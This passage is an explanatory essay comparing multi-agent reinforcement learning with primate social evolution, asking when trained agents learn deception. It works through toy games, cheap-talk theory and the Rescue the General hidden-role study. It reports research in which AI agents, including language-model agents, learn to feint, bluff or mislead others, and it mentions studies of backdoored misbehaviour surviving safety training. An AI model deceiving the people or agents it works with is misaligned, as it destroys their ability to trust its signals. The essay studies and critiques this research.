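# How multi-agent training differs from primate social evolution, and what the differences mean for deception

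## The hypothesis, the training method and the comparison between them

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the claim that competing and cooperating within social groups was a main driver of primate intelligence, including the ability to deceive. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a method in artificial intelligence that trains several agents in one environment, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its reward. Multi-agent training resembles primate social evolution in that other individuals make up much of the problem each individual has to solve, and any individual that gets better at the problem makes it harder for the rest. But the two processes also differ greatly. For instance, a programmer writes the agents' rewards, and the agents have no relatives or offspring. Whether deception that appears in training is the kind that evolution would have produced under the same pressure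 depends on these differences.

### The hypothesis and its critics

Until the 1980s most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with physical problems such as finding food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, describes how that view lost support. In 1966 Alison Jolly noticed that the lemurs she studied were highly social but inept with objects, and suggested that social life might have produced intelligence instead of the other way round. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued this more fully ten years later. In 1982 the primatologist Frans de Waal used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees chose their allies, and in 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the theory and the evidence in a book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its name.

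In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked why apes can reason so impressively in laboratories when he knew of no practical problem in the wild that called for such reasoning. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. He proposed that the hard problems come from dealing with other animals. A rival reacts, so an animal planning a move has to allow for several replies, as in chess. The evidence about what the rival will do is also ambiguous and changes with the animal's own actions.

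Humphrey then added an argument about inheritance, which the comparison with machine training relies on heavily. An animal's adversaries in this game belong to its own breeding community. If outwitting them brings social success, and social success brings more offspring, then any heritable trait that helps will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer adversaries than the last. Humphrey called this a ratchet. Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, later modelled such an arms race mathematically and found that it could produce significant cognitive abilities within 10,000 to 20,000 generations. The ratchet could therefore have worked fast enough to matter, although the model doesn't show that it did.

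The name "Machiavellian" causes some confusion because it suggests deceit. Byrne stresses that the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and alliances as much as deceit, and Machiavelli advised his prince to be kind and generous for as long as this benefited him.

The main rival to the social hypothesis is the "ecological brain" hypothesis, which *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* presents alongside it. It holds that primates needed larger brains to build the mental representations that efficient foraging requires. Fruit-eating primates do have larger brains relative to body size than leaf-eaters, while relative brain size does not follow measures of social complexity. Byrne replies that relative size measures the burden a brain places on its owner, while absolute size is the better guide to what the brain can do, and studies of primates have regularly found that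 absolute size rises with group size. He finds the apes harder to explain. They seem better than monkeys at representing what others have in mind, yet they live in groups no larger than those of many monkeys and differ from them mainly in technical skill. He concludes that the social hypothesis cannot be the complete explanation its supporters may once have hoped for.

Recent work has not resolved the matter. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, combines the social and diet accounts, arguing that brains grew in lineages that relied on large groups for protection against predators, but only where the species also began eating more fruit. Behavioural tests have given conflicting results, according to *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, and the link between social life and cognition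 remains unclear. The comparison with machine training can hold despite much of this uncertainty, because it needs only the narrower claim that living among rivals who know one another rewards skill at misleading them. That claim is compatible with the diet account.

### Tactical deception

Byrne and Whiten introduced the term "tactical deception" in 1985 after watching baboons. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) restates the definition. The act comes from the animal's normal repertoire, and the animal rarely uses it outside its usual honest context. Another individual who knows the animal is likely to misread the act, and the animal gains from the misreading.

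In one of their own records, a young male chacma baboon attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running over a hill with aggressive calls. The male saw them coming, stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator or a neighbouring troop. The adults stopped, looked the same way and never attacked him. The observers searched with binoculars but found neither a predator nor another troop.

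The trick works only because a staring baboon has usually seen something, which gives others a reason to look. Whiten and Byrne point out that a dupe will learn to recognise a repeated false alarm, and that a primate caught deceiving others may lose the help it depends on. They therefore expected deception to be subtle and rare. A questionnaire sent to 115 primatologists produced 75 candidate records of deception, many of them anecdotes about a single event.

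The definition doesn't require the baboon to have a theory about what the adults believe. McNally and Jackson (2013) state in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* that an individual can deceive without holding any belief about the effects of its actions. Researchers can therefore apply the definition to neural networks without first settling whether the networks have beliefs.

### Multi-agent training in one small game

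A toy game illustrates the basic terms of multi-agent training. The game has two bushes and two agents, A and B. At the start, the program hides a fruit under one of the bushes at random. Each agent receives an observation, which is the part of the game's state that the program passes to it. Only A's observation includes the fruit's location. A takes one step towards a bush. B observes the step and runs to the bush it chooses. A then goes to the fruit.

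The program now gives each agent a reward, which is a number. An agent alone at the fruit gets 1. If both are there, each gets 0.5. An agent at the empty bush gets 0, and A loses 0.1 for the detour if its first step was towards the empty bush. This completes one episode, which is a run of the environment from start to end. Everything in the environment then resets, and only the changes that training has made inside the agents carry over.

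What it changes is their policies. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into actions, or more exactly into a probability for each available action. A's policy here comes down to one number, the probability *q* of a feint, meaning a first step towards the empty bush. B's comes down to the probability *p* of following A's step instead of running to the other bush. The numbers inside the network, its weights, start out random, so *p* and *q* both begin near one half. After each episode an algorithm adjusts the weights. One of the simplest update rules is

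$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

θ stands for the agent's weights, *o* for its observation, *a* for its action, and π for the probability that the policy gave to that action. *R* is the resulting reward, *b* is the agent's recent average reward, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward was above the recent average, and in the opposite direction if it was below. Neither agent receives any instruction about honesty or about the other agent.

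If B follows A's step with probability *p*, an honest A earns 1 − 0.5*p* on average, because B shares the fruit whenever it follows. A feinting A earns 0.4 + 0.5*p*. The difference is *p* − 0.6, so feinting is better for A only when B follows more than 60% of the time. B does better by following as long as A feints in fewer than half of the episodes.

So training first makes A honest. While B chooses more or less at random, a feint reduces A's reward by 0.1 and gains nothing. As A's first steps point towards the fruit more often, B's updates make it more likely to follow them. Once B follows often enough, an occasional random feint earns A 0.9, compared with 0.5 for honesty, and A feints more often. B's updates then make it less likely to follow, feints lose their advantage, and A drifts back towards honesty. At *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour, but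 simple learners often circle such a point without settling on it. The feint fits the definition of tactical deception reasonably well. A uses an ordinary act, B misreads it, and A benefits, though B "knows" A only in the sense that earlier episodes with A have shaped B's weights.

Research environments are much larger, but their agents start out just as ignorant. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents to produce, trade and eat goods in a simulated landscape, each for its own reward. At first the agents did not know what their observations meant, what their actions did, or that the other moving things had goals. They still learned to barter, and their prices came to follow local abundance. Some agents began carrying goods from places where they were cheap to places where they were expensive.

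### Why researchers draw the comparison

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2019), made the fullest early case that evolution and multi-agent training share a mechanism. It begins with the board game Go. A single player asked to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a 19-by-19 grid soon finds that placing them along the edge works, and then has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones in between produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. The rules hardly change, but the opponent makes the game difficult, and the difficulty grows as the opponent improves.

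Progress in training cleverer agents can be limited by the need to keep designing harder environments by hand, which Leibo and colleagues call "the problem problem". They propose that interacting learners solve it by giving one another new challenges. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best reply changes too, so the other has something new to learn, and its new behaviour then gives the first player something to learn. They call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, and offer Humphrey's account of primate intelligence as an example. In that account, increasingly clever partners create the need for still more cleverness, until anatomy prevents the brain from growing further.

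Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, give deception a more central role in a process they call "Machiavellian selection". Animals that live together for a long time can trade favours. Once they do, individuals can gain by taking favours without returning them, then by detecting cheats, and then by cheating in ways that escape detection. Each step creates the conditions for the next, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the sequence might produce runaway growth in cognition. They see such processes as a possible route to more capable machines. *Evolving Deception* (2026) applies evolutionary vocabulary to newer systems. It reports that competing language-model agents drift towards deceptive behaviour over repeated rounds of self-improvement, and describes deception in this setting as an "evolutionarily stable strategy",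 a biological term for a strategy that rivals cannot displace once it is common.

Both groups of theorists also saw limits to the parallel. An autocurriculum can cycle, as in the fruit game and rock-paper-scissors, so that agents endlessly relearn old strategies. Leibo and colleagues think that humans escaped such loops through an exceptionally long cultural memory. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote in 2024 that multi-agent algorithms still failed at what they call compounding innovation, in which each invention builds on earlier ones. Learning in these systems typically ends in a fixed point or a cycle. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of strategies shrinks as skill rises, until only a few remain that beat one another in a cycle. For deception, this means that a training run may well produce a feint and a defence against it and then stop, whereas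 Humphrey's ratchet was supposed to continue.

### Evolution over generations, or learning within a life

Leibo and colleagues deliberately use one term, "adaptive unit", for a species evolving genetically and for a single reinforcement learner. They have mathematical grounds for it. Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For the feint in the fruit game, the equation reads

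$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q\,(1-q)\,(p-0.6)$$

The equation describes natural selection if *q* is the fraction of animals in a population that are born feinters, and some simple forms of reinforcement learning if *q* is the fraction of episodes in which one agent feints. A reader can't tell from the equation which of the two a training run represents, and what counts as a flaw in the comparison depends heavily on that choice.

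If training corresponds to evolution, then the weights correspond to the genome, the update to selection, and an episode roughly to a life. It is then odd that no agent is born or has kin, and that a programmer rather than reproduction determines what counts as success. The reset at the end of an episode looks harmless, because animals don't inherit their parents' memories. If training instead corresponds to one animal learning as it grows up, the lack of offspring is no longer a problem, because a monkey can learn a trick without reproducing. But the reset becomes very strange, as though the whole troop lost its memory after every encounter. The blank start also becomes strange, because, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note, cooperating animals don't work out social life from nothing but inherit hormonal systems that attach them to particular companions.

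The primate evidence suggests that both inheritance and learning contribute to deception. According to Byrne, observers report tactical deception only in certain individuals, and its form varies even within a species, so genes are unlikely to specify the tricks. He thinks most of the records reflect learning from coincidence. A baboon might happen to look up during a chase, find that its pursuer stops to look too, and do it again the next time. The species inherits the abilities that make such learning possible: recognising individuals, remembering ranks and past favours, and learning a new tactic within a very few trials. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) likewise ties deception to rapid learning and extensive social knowledge.

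Primates evolved the ability to learn over many generations, and individual animals then learned particular tricks within their lifetimes. In the fruit game, and in much of multi-agent reinforcement learning, a single training process has to do both. Training seems closer to lifetime learning as an account of how a particular trick appears, and closer to evolution as an account of how a general capacity to deceive grows. Some differences between training and primate life matter for one of these comparisons and hardly at all for the other.

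### Three questions to ask of each difference

Under either reading, a difference can affect deception by changing how much an agent gains from deceiving others, whether it learns to do so, or how well its victims resist.

The most obvious influence on deception is its payoff. If the penalty for A's detour rises from 0.1 to 0.4, A gains from the feint only if B follows more than 90% of the time. Among primates, the payoff also depends on much later consequences, such as the help a liar loses when caught, and on the value of what there is to steal. The value of what there is to steal may be why McNally and Jackson found more recorded deception in primate species that cooperate in more ways.

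A profitable deception can still fail to appear, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what an agent already does. The first factor in the equation above is *q*, so if *q* is zero it stays at zero, however large the reward. Johanson and colleagues compare the difficulty to training a pigeon to bowl by waiting for it to bowl unprompted. In the fruit game the feint is a single step, and an untrained network makes it about half the time. Longer deceptions are much harder to find by chance. One gorilla in Whiten and Byrne's collection spent about forty minutes building six nests, each a little nearer to an infant that she apparently wanted to reach. An agent choosing at random among five actions would produce one particular sequence of twenty steps about once in 95 trillion attempts. If an agent starts with some relevant behaviour, from whatever source, reinforcement learning can build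 on it.

Finally, the victims also learn. Tufted capuchin monkeys give false predator alarms to distract others from contested food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) report in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* that listeners often ignore the calls in those situations. B does something similar when it stops following A's first step. How soon B stops depends on how fast it learns, what it can observe and what it remembers, and the training method sets all of these.

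A single difference can make deception both easier to discover and less rewarding. Programmers often make agents act at random some of the time so that they try new things. Suppose A and B each act at random in 40% of episodes. A will keep trying feints even if its policy has become almost perfectly honest, so it discovers the feint more easily. But B can now follow A's step at most 80% of the time, because half of its random choices go the other way, and the most a feint can gain over honesty falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If they act at random in 80% of episodes, the gain disappears.

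A difference between multi-agent training and primate evolution inflates deception if it makes deception more frequent or more skilled than the same social pressure would in a primate-like lineage, and suppresses deception if it makes it less frequent or less skilled. One difference may do both, because frequency and skill can change in opposite directions. When victims are wary, for example, crude tricks no longer benefit the deceiver, so deception becomes rarer, but the tricks that still work are more skilled.

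The primate side of the comparison is also hard to measure. Researchers have no lineage of apes that lived under the rules of a training run, and field records are too sparse and anecdotal to yield a rate of deception to compare with a simulated one. The evidence can indicate the direction of most of the differences, but rarely their size.

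## Rewards chosen by a designer

In the fruit game, A's honesty depends on a few numbers that a programmer chose, such as the penalty of 0.1 for a detour. If the penalty were more than 0.5, A would never feint, however trusting B was. No designer sets such numbers for a baboon. Natural selection favours baboons with high fitness, roughly those that leave many surviving offspring, but a baboon is motivated by hunger, a desire for company and a dislike of losing fights rather than by fitness itself.

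### Fitness works through drives

In artificial intelligence, an engineer supplies the reward, while animals' motives ultimately come from evolution (*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, 2025). According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them preferences of some kind instead.

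Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the relation between fitness and preferences into a search problem. They took an agent that learns, a range of environments *E* in which it might live, and a fitness function *F* that scores the history *h* of its whole life. The best reward function *r* is the one that produces the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it:

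$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The agent learns only from *r* and has no access to *F*. The definition doesn't require *r* and *F* to be similar, and in the experiments they weren't.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step, or −0.05 if it was also thirsty. Agents with this small extra penalty for thirst gained far more fitness than agents whose reward depended on food alone. A much larger penalty for thirst reduced fitness, because those agents drank when they should have been eating.

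A second experiment put the food in boxes and, in one version, supplied none for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function in that version made opening boxes attractive in itself. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and could eat as soon as food arrived. Monkeys seem to have a similar drive. Singh and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recall Harry Harlow's observation that rhesus monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles without outside reward.

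The same reasoning ought to apply to social drives. A monkey that cheats a companion gains food today but may lack an ally in next month's fight. If it is attached to the companion, the quarrel is unpleasant at once, much as thirst bothered the simulated agent before it had missed a meal. An agent rewarded only for food has to learn the connection from the ally's later absence, and may never learn it if that loss comes too late. This should make deception more common in training than among primates. Lacking a drive for status would have the opposite effect. If primates find outranking a rival satisfying in itself, they have a reason to outwit others even when no food is at stake, and the agent does not. It's hard to say which effect matters more.

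*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises the agent's fitness. When all the agents in a population learn at once, the best such reward keeps changing, because each agent's prospects depend on what the others have learned. A reward fixed by a programmer before training can therefore become a poor guide to fitness during an arms race. Evolved drives can also become outdated, but selection continues to revise them.

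### Letting the reward evolve

A researcher who doesn't want to write the agents' motives can try to evolve them. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, did this in two games with five players each. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick everything quickly ruin the orchard. The reward of agent *i* had two parts:

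$$r_i = r_i^{E} + u_i(\mathbf{f}_i)$$

Each agent's reward had two parts. The first was the apples it gained in the game, minus losses from fines that agents could impose on one another. The second came from a very small neural network that served as an innate social drive, and its inputs were measures of how well each of the five players had been doing. Agents learned their behaviour by reinforcement within the games, while a slower evolutionary process copied and mutated these networks.

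Without evolved drives, the group's total reward fell to zero in Cleanup and settled at 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets by picking as fast as it can. When drives evolved for their owner's individual success and partners were chosen at random, groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Wang and colleagues found that such drives tended to become selfish. Groups did well when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another, and also when all five players shared a drive that evolved to raise the group's total reward.

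So whether the evolved motives were selfish or cooperative depended on what the researchers selected for. Wang and colleagues no longer wrote the motives, but they still wrote the fitness function and decided whether motives would be selected by one agent's success or by the whole group's. Selection also acts on wild primates at some level, but how they live and breed determines that level, and nobody chooses it for the behaviour it will produce.

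The agents in the experiment also could not deceive each other about how well they were doing, because each agent's drive received the other players' true rewards. Wang and colleagues name noisy signals, comparable to a smile or a frown, and deception as next steps. Those additions would bring their method much closer to primate life.

### Two rivals have nothing to tell each other

A designer can determine how agents treat one another without rewarding any particular treatment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent for a while, but neither agent gets a reward for that. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, the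 same learning algorithm had produced aggressive agents where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and much more peaceful ones where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. Scarcity presumably makes primates quarrelsome too, so the result is not just an artefact, but in the game the designer decides how scarce the apples are.

Deception depends heavily on how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, while in a mixed-motive game their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The distinction matters most for what economists call cheap talk. Sending a message of this kind doesn't in itself reduce the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything, and the message can't be checked. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) ascribe all three properties to language in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

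*When Less is More* (2025) provides a simple case of opposed interests. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it, truthfully or not. The receiver believes the report or doesn't. The receiver gains by being right about the coin, and the sender gains *b* if the receiver is wrong and loses *c* if it is right. If receivers believe a fraction *x* of reports, a lie earns *xb* − (1 − *x*)*c* on average and the truth earns (1 − *x*)*b* − *xc*. The difference is

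$$(2x-1)(b+c)$$

so lying is better if receivers believe more than half of what they hear, and telling the truth is better if they believe less than half. Receivers, for their part, should believe only if most reports are true. The one stable arrangement is for senders to lie half the time and receivers to believe half the time. Senders still make plenty of false statements, but the receiver does exactly as well as it would by not listening.

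The argument holds for any two-player game with completely opposed interests. As Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, if a message helped the receiver choose better, that choice would hurt the sender, who would then have sent something else. Economists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it.

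The fruit game is nearly constant-sum, because the two agents' rewards always add up to 1 apart from the reward lost to the detour. At equilibrium, A's first step is towards the wrong bush half the time, so B learns nothing from watching that step.

Trained agents mostly behave as the theory predicts. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) report that earlier machine-learning research had only negative results when competing agents tried to learn to communicate by standard reinforcement learning. But learners may never reach equilibrium, and while their behaviour is still changing, a lie can occasionally work. Noukhovitch and colleagues also cite work by the philosopher Elliott Wagner in which some information persists in zero-sum signalling.

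Bluffing survives for another reason. Suppose that two poker players have each put 1 into the pot. The first draws a strong or a weak card with equal probability and, after looking at it, may bet 1 more. If the first player bets, the second, who holds a middling card, must either pay 1 to see the first player's card or give up the pot. At equilibrium the first player bets with every strong card and a third of the weak ones, and the second player gives up in response to a third of the bets. Unlike talk, a bet puts money at risk, and three-quarters of bets come from strong cards, so the second player can't afford to ignore them and some bluffs succeed.

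Concealment also survives, since a player gains by hiding information from a watching rival. Training in two-player zero-sum games should therefore produce concealment and feints but hardly any effective lies. Few primates live under such conditions. Even if a troop were fighting over a fixed amount of food, any two members could share an interest against a third, which would give them a reason to communicate with each other.

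### When messages are worth believing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed what happens when two parties' interests neither fully conflict nor fully agree. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the model with a job applicant named Sally. Her ability *t* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. The employer wants to estimate *t* correctly because the estimate will determine her pay and workload. Sally wants the employer to think her ability is *t* + *b*, because she wants better pay but not a job she can't do.

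No exact claim can be credible. If the employer accepted Sally's figure, she would add *b* to the truth. If it subtracted *b* to correct for this, she would add 2*b*. But a vague claim can work. Suppose that she can only say "low" or "high", and that the employer takes "low" to mean an ability below some boundary *a*. Its best estimates are then *a*/2 after "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 after "high". For the boundary to hold, an applicant exactly at *a* must not care which she says, so her ideal estimate *a* + *b* has to lie midway between the two:

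$$a+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1+a}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{1}{2}-2b$$

With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the employer's estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. An applicant of ability 0.2 wants the employer to estimate 0.3. She still says "low" because 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. If *b* is 0.25 or more, no boundary works and only babbling remains. If *b* is 0.01, Sally can truthfully report one of as many as seven bands. The more closely the two sides' interests agree, the more a sender can convey through talk alone. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected parts of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

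Nobody is fooled in this model. Sally is vague, but the employer's estimate is right on average. Successful lying needs a listener who can't tell whether the speaker's interests agree with its own, and Crawford and Sobel left out that uncertainty.

Suppose the fruit game is changed so that in a share *s* of episodes the fruit is too heavy for one agent, and each agent gets 1 if both go to it and 0 otherwise. Only A sees whether the fruit is heavy, and A can now signal "left" or "right" without losing any reward. A does best to signal truthfully when the fruit is heavy and falsely when it is light. B earns *s* on average if it trusts every signal, and 0.5(1 − *s*) if it always goes to the bush A did not name. Trust is therefore better whenever *s* is more than one-third. This means A can lie successfully in almost two-thirds of all episodes while B still does best by trusting every signal.

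In the earlier version, B could counter the feint by no longer following. In the new version, B would lose more from distrust than it does from the lies. The pursuers of the baboon that stared across the valley were in a similar position, because they could not safely ignore a possible predator. The greater loss from distrust may also help explain McNally and Jackson's finding that recorded deception is more common in the more cooperative primates.

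Early experiments suggested that selfish learning agents wouldn't talk at all. Lazaridou and Baroni describe negotiating agents that could exchange free messages and proposals. When each agent learned to maximize its own reward, they coordinated only through the proposals. Noukhovitch and colleagues showed that whether selfish agents communicate depends on how much their interests conflict. In their main game, the sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, a fixed angle apart. The sender knows the targets' positions and sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each loses more the farther that point is from its own target. Messages carried less information as the angle grew, with hardly any at 120° and none at 180°, where the game is zero-sum.

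Simple arithmetic makes this pattern plausible. An uninformed receiver misses the sender's target by 90° on average. If the sender reveals everything, the receiver goes straight to its own target and misses the sender's by the angle between the two targets. Complete honesty therefore stops benefiting the sender when that angle reaches 90°. Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, because a message can change what a receiver does without benefiting the receiver. In a negotiation game, they found that one of the two agents learned to hide its proposals.

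*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studied language-model agents that shared a resource and could freely declare what they intended to do next. The declarations helped the group use the resource sustainably, but agents also used them to mislead their neighbours. They almost never engaged in backstabbing, the worst form of lying the study distinguishes. The study suggests that one possible reason is a fear of retaliation carried over from the models' original training. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain the agents' behaviour.

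Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question one another's statements less, than game theory suggests. The standard model assumes that a liar feels no discomfort and suffers no punishment. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for apples or points fits the first assumption. If evolution gave primates some reluctance to mislead companions, training agents without that reluctance increases deception in any game where messages can be believed.

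### Rescue the General

Most of these games reduce deception to a single choice between a true and a false signal. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, wanted agents to have to mislead others through long sequences of ordinary actions, so they built Rescue the General, a game like Werewolf and Among Us in which players don't know who is on their side.

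The main version has six soldiers, four blue, one red and one green, on a map of 32 by 32 tiles. The blue soldiers know in which direction a general lies and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier doesn't know where the general is and has to find and shoot him. The green soldier is a lumberjack who collects wood and has no stake in what happens to the general. Soldiers can move and shoot but not speak. Each has a personal colour that lets others track what it has done, but only red can see which team the soldiers in view belong to.

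| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General killed | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| General rescued | −10 | 0 | +10 in total |
| Time runs out | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The total blue reward for a rescue includes small amounts for reaching the general and moving him. The game is almost zero-sum between red and blue. Red still has a chance to deceive blue, because each blue soldier needs a partner and can't be sure who the other blues are.

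Aitchison and colleagues gave some red agents an extra reward for misleading others about their role. It rests on Bayes' rule. Suppose red takes action *a*. An observer who knows how each role tends to behave should multiply its belief that the soldier is red by

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a\mid h)}{\sum_{z}\pi_{z}(a\mid h)\,P(z)}$$

Here π is the probability that a soldier of a given role would take the action in situation *h*, and *P*(*z*) is the observer's current belief that the soldier has role *z*. The bonus, −log ρ, is positive if the action makes the soldier look less red and negative if it makes the soldier look more red.

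A blue soldier that has seen nothing yet might give each of the others a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. If a red soldier then walks up to a tree, which a green soldier would do with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1, ρ is 0.1/0.18, or 0.56. The blue soldier's belief that the other is red falls from 20% to 11%, and the red soldier earns a bonus of 0.59. If the red soldier instead does something that red soldiers do half the time and others 5% of the time, the belief rises to 71% and the red soldier loses 1.27.

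Red has to estimate all this from its own point of view, including what the observer believes red has seen. Shooting at the general therefore reveals little about red's role if the observer doesn't know the general is there. An observer who is already certain of red's role adds almost nothing to the bonus, so red has no incentive to keep pretending in front of it.

Aitchison and colleagues gave red the bonus in four training runs and gave no bonus in another four. Each run lasted 300 million interactions. Early tests indicated that about a quarter of red's reward would come from the bonus. The researchers also tried separate networks for the roles and a value estimate based on all players' observations, but neither made much difference.

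Red learned to collect the bonus. By the end of training, blue soldiers gave the true roles of the players an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. Aitchison and colleagues say a blue soldier would score 0.659 by using only its own role and the number of players of each kind. They conclude that the deceivers left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing.

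That conclusion is doubtful, because the 95% intervals (0.617 ± 0.08 and 0.707 ± 0.07) overlap and both include 0.659. The 0.659 benchmark also looks wrong. The averages are geometric, and counting gives 0.659 if one of the five other players differs from the other four (the sixth root of 0.8⁴ × 0.2). In this game the five others are three blues, a red and a green, for whom the same calculation gives about 0.45. Against 0.45, blue learned something from watching in both conditions, though perhaps less when red had the bonus.

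Misleading blue didn't help red much. The bonus raised red's score from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10. Under the payoffs above, this means red avoided losing in roughly 6 to 9% of games without the bonus and 14 to 19% with it. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but eventually did just as well.

Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that either deception is worth less to red than they had expected, or effective deception is hard to find. The small rise in score is some evidence for the first explanation. There is a hint of the second in an early version of the game, which let soldiers vote to remove a player. The agents never learned to use their votes effectively, so the researchers dropped voting.

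The green agent was given no reason to deceive, but it became more deceptive as training went on. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, which made blue hostile to anything that looked green, so green had to stop looking green to survive. But red learned to deceive only in the runs where it got a bonus for it, so this explanation fits the other runs less well. "Deceptive" here means only that green scored well on −log ρ, the formula for the bonus, by acting unlike a typical green soldier. The experiment didn't separately establish that green gained from being misread, which the definition of tactical deception requires.

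### Which experiments could test the hypothesis

Researchers use the word "emergent" for deception that entered experiments in very different ways. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies language models playing Among Us, reviews earlier studies, some of which let deception arise in open-ended play, while others deliberately inserted hidden misbehaviour into a model to see whether it survived safety training. The paper concludes from these studies together that deception "is not merely an engineered behavior". That may be true, but the experiments that deliberately inserted misbehaviour can't support it.

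In some experiments the designer rewards deception directly, as with the red agents that receive the bonus and the sender in the coin game, which is rewarded only when the receiver is wrong. Such experiments can show whether a learning algorithm is capable of deception and how well the deceived agents cope, but not that living among rivals would produce deception, because the researchers built it into the reward.

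In other cases, such as Among Us, poker and Rescue the General without the bonus, the designer rewards only winning, but the rules make deception a good way to win. A game with secret roles builds in the occasions for deceit that group life is supposed to create, so it can't test whether group life creates them. It can still test a later step in Humphrey's argument, that learners discover how to deceive and their victims then force them to get better at it. The red agents trained without the bonus are a negative result for that step, but a limited one, because it comes from four runs of one game.

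Testing the hypothesis requires experiments in which the designer neither rewards deception nor builds the game around it. The green agent comes closest to this in Rescue the General, but it played with others who had secret roles, perhaps including a red agent that was rewarded for deceiving. Aitchison and colleagues cite a better candidate, in which teams of robots competing for food evolved deceptive signals. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* were not instructed to deceive either. But these language models deceived at a rate above 0.84 before any rounds of self-improvement, so their deception can't have originated in competition between them.

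A fair test would reward agents for something like food and survival, and give them reasons both to help and to compete with one another. Deception should be possible but not necessary for doing well. The researchers would then have to vary the social pressure while holding everything else constant, as Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples, and see whether deception increases with it. They would also have to choose the payoffs before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough payoffs will find some that make agents lie, and that wouldn't show that social life leads to deception.

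## Kinship and reproduction

Programmers usually reward an agent only for its own apples or points. A baboon, by contrast, shares genes with some of the animals it might cheat, so a lie that harms them also harms its own genetic success. Agents have no such relatives, so they should have more to gain from lying. Training also leaves out reproduction, which is what primates ultimately compete for. Agents have no mates to win or infants to feed, so they have fewer things to lie about.

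### Hamilton's rule and a lying game

Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much likelier than chance two individuals are to share genes. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproductive success plus its effect on its relatives' success, weighted by relatedness. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others will spread:

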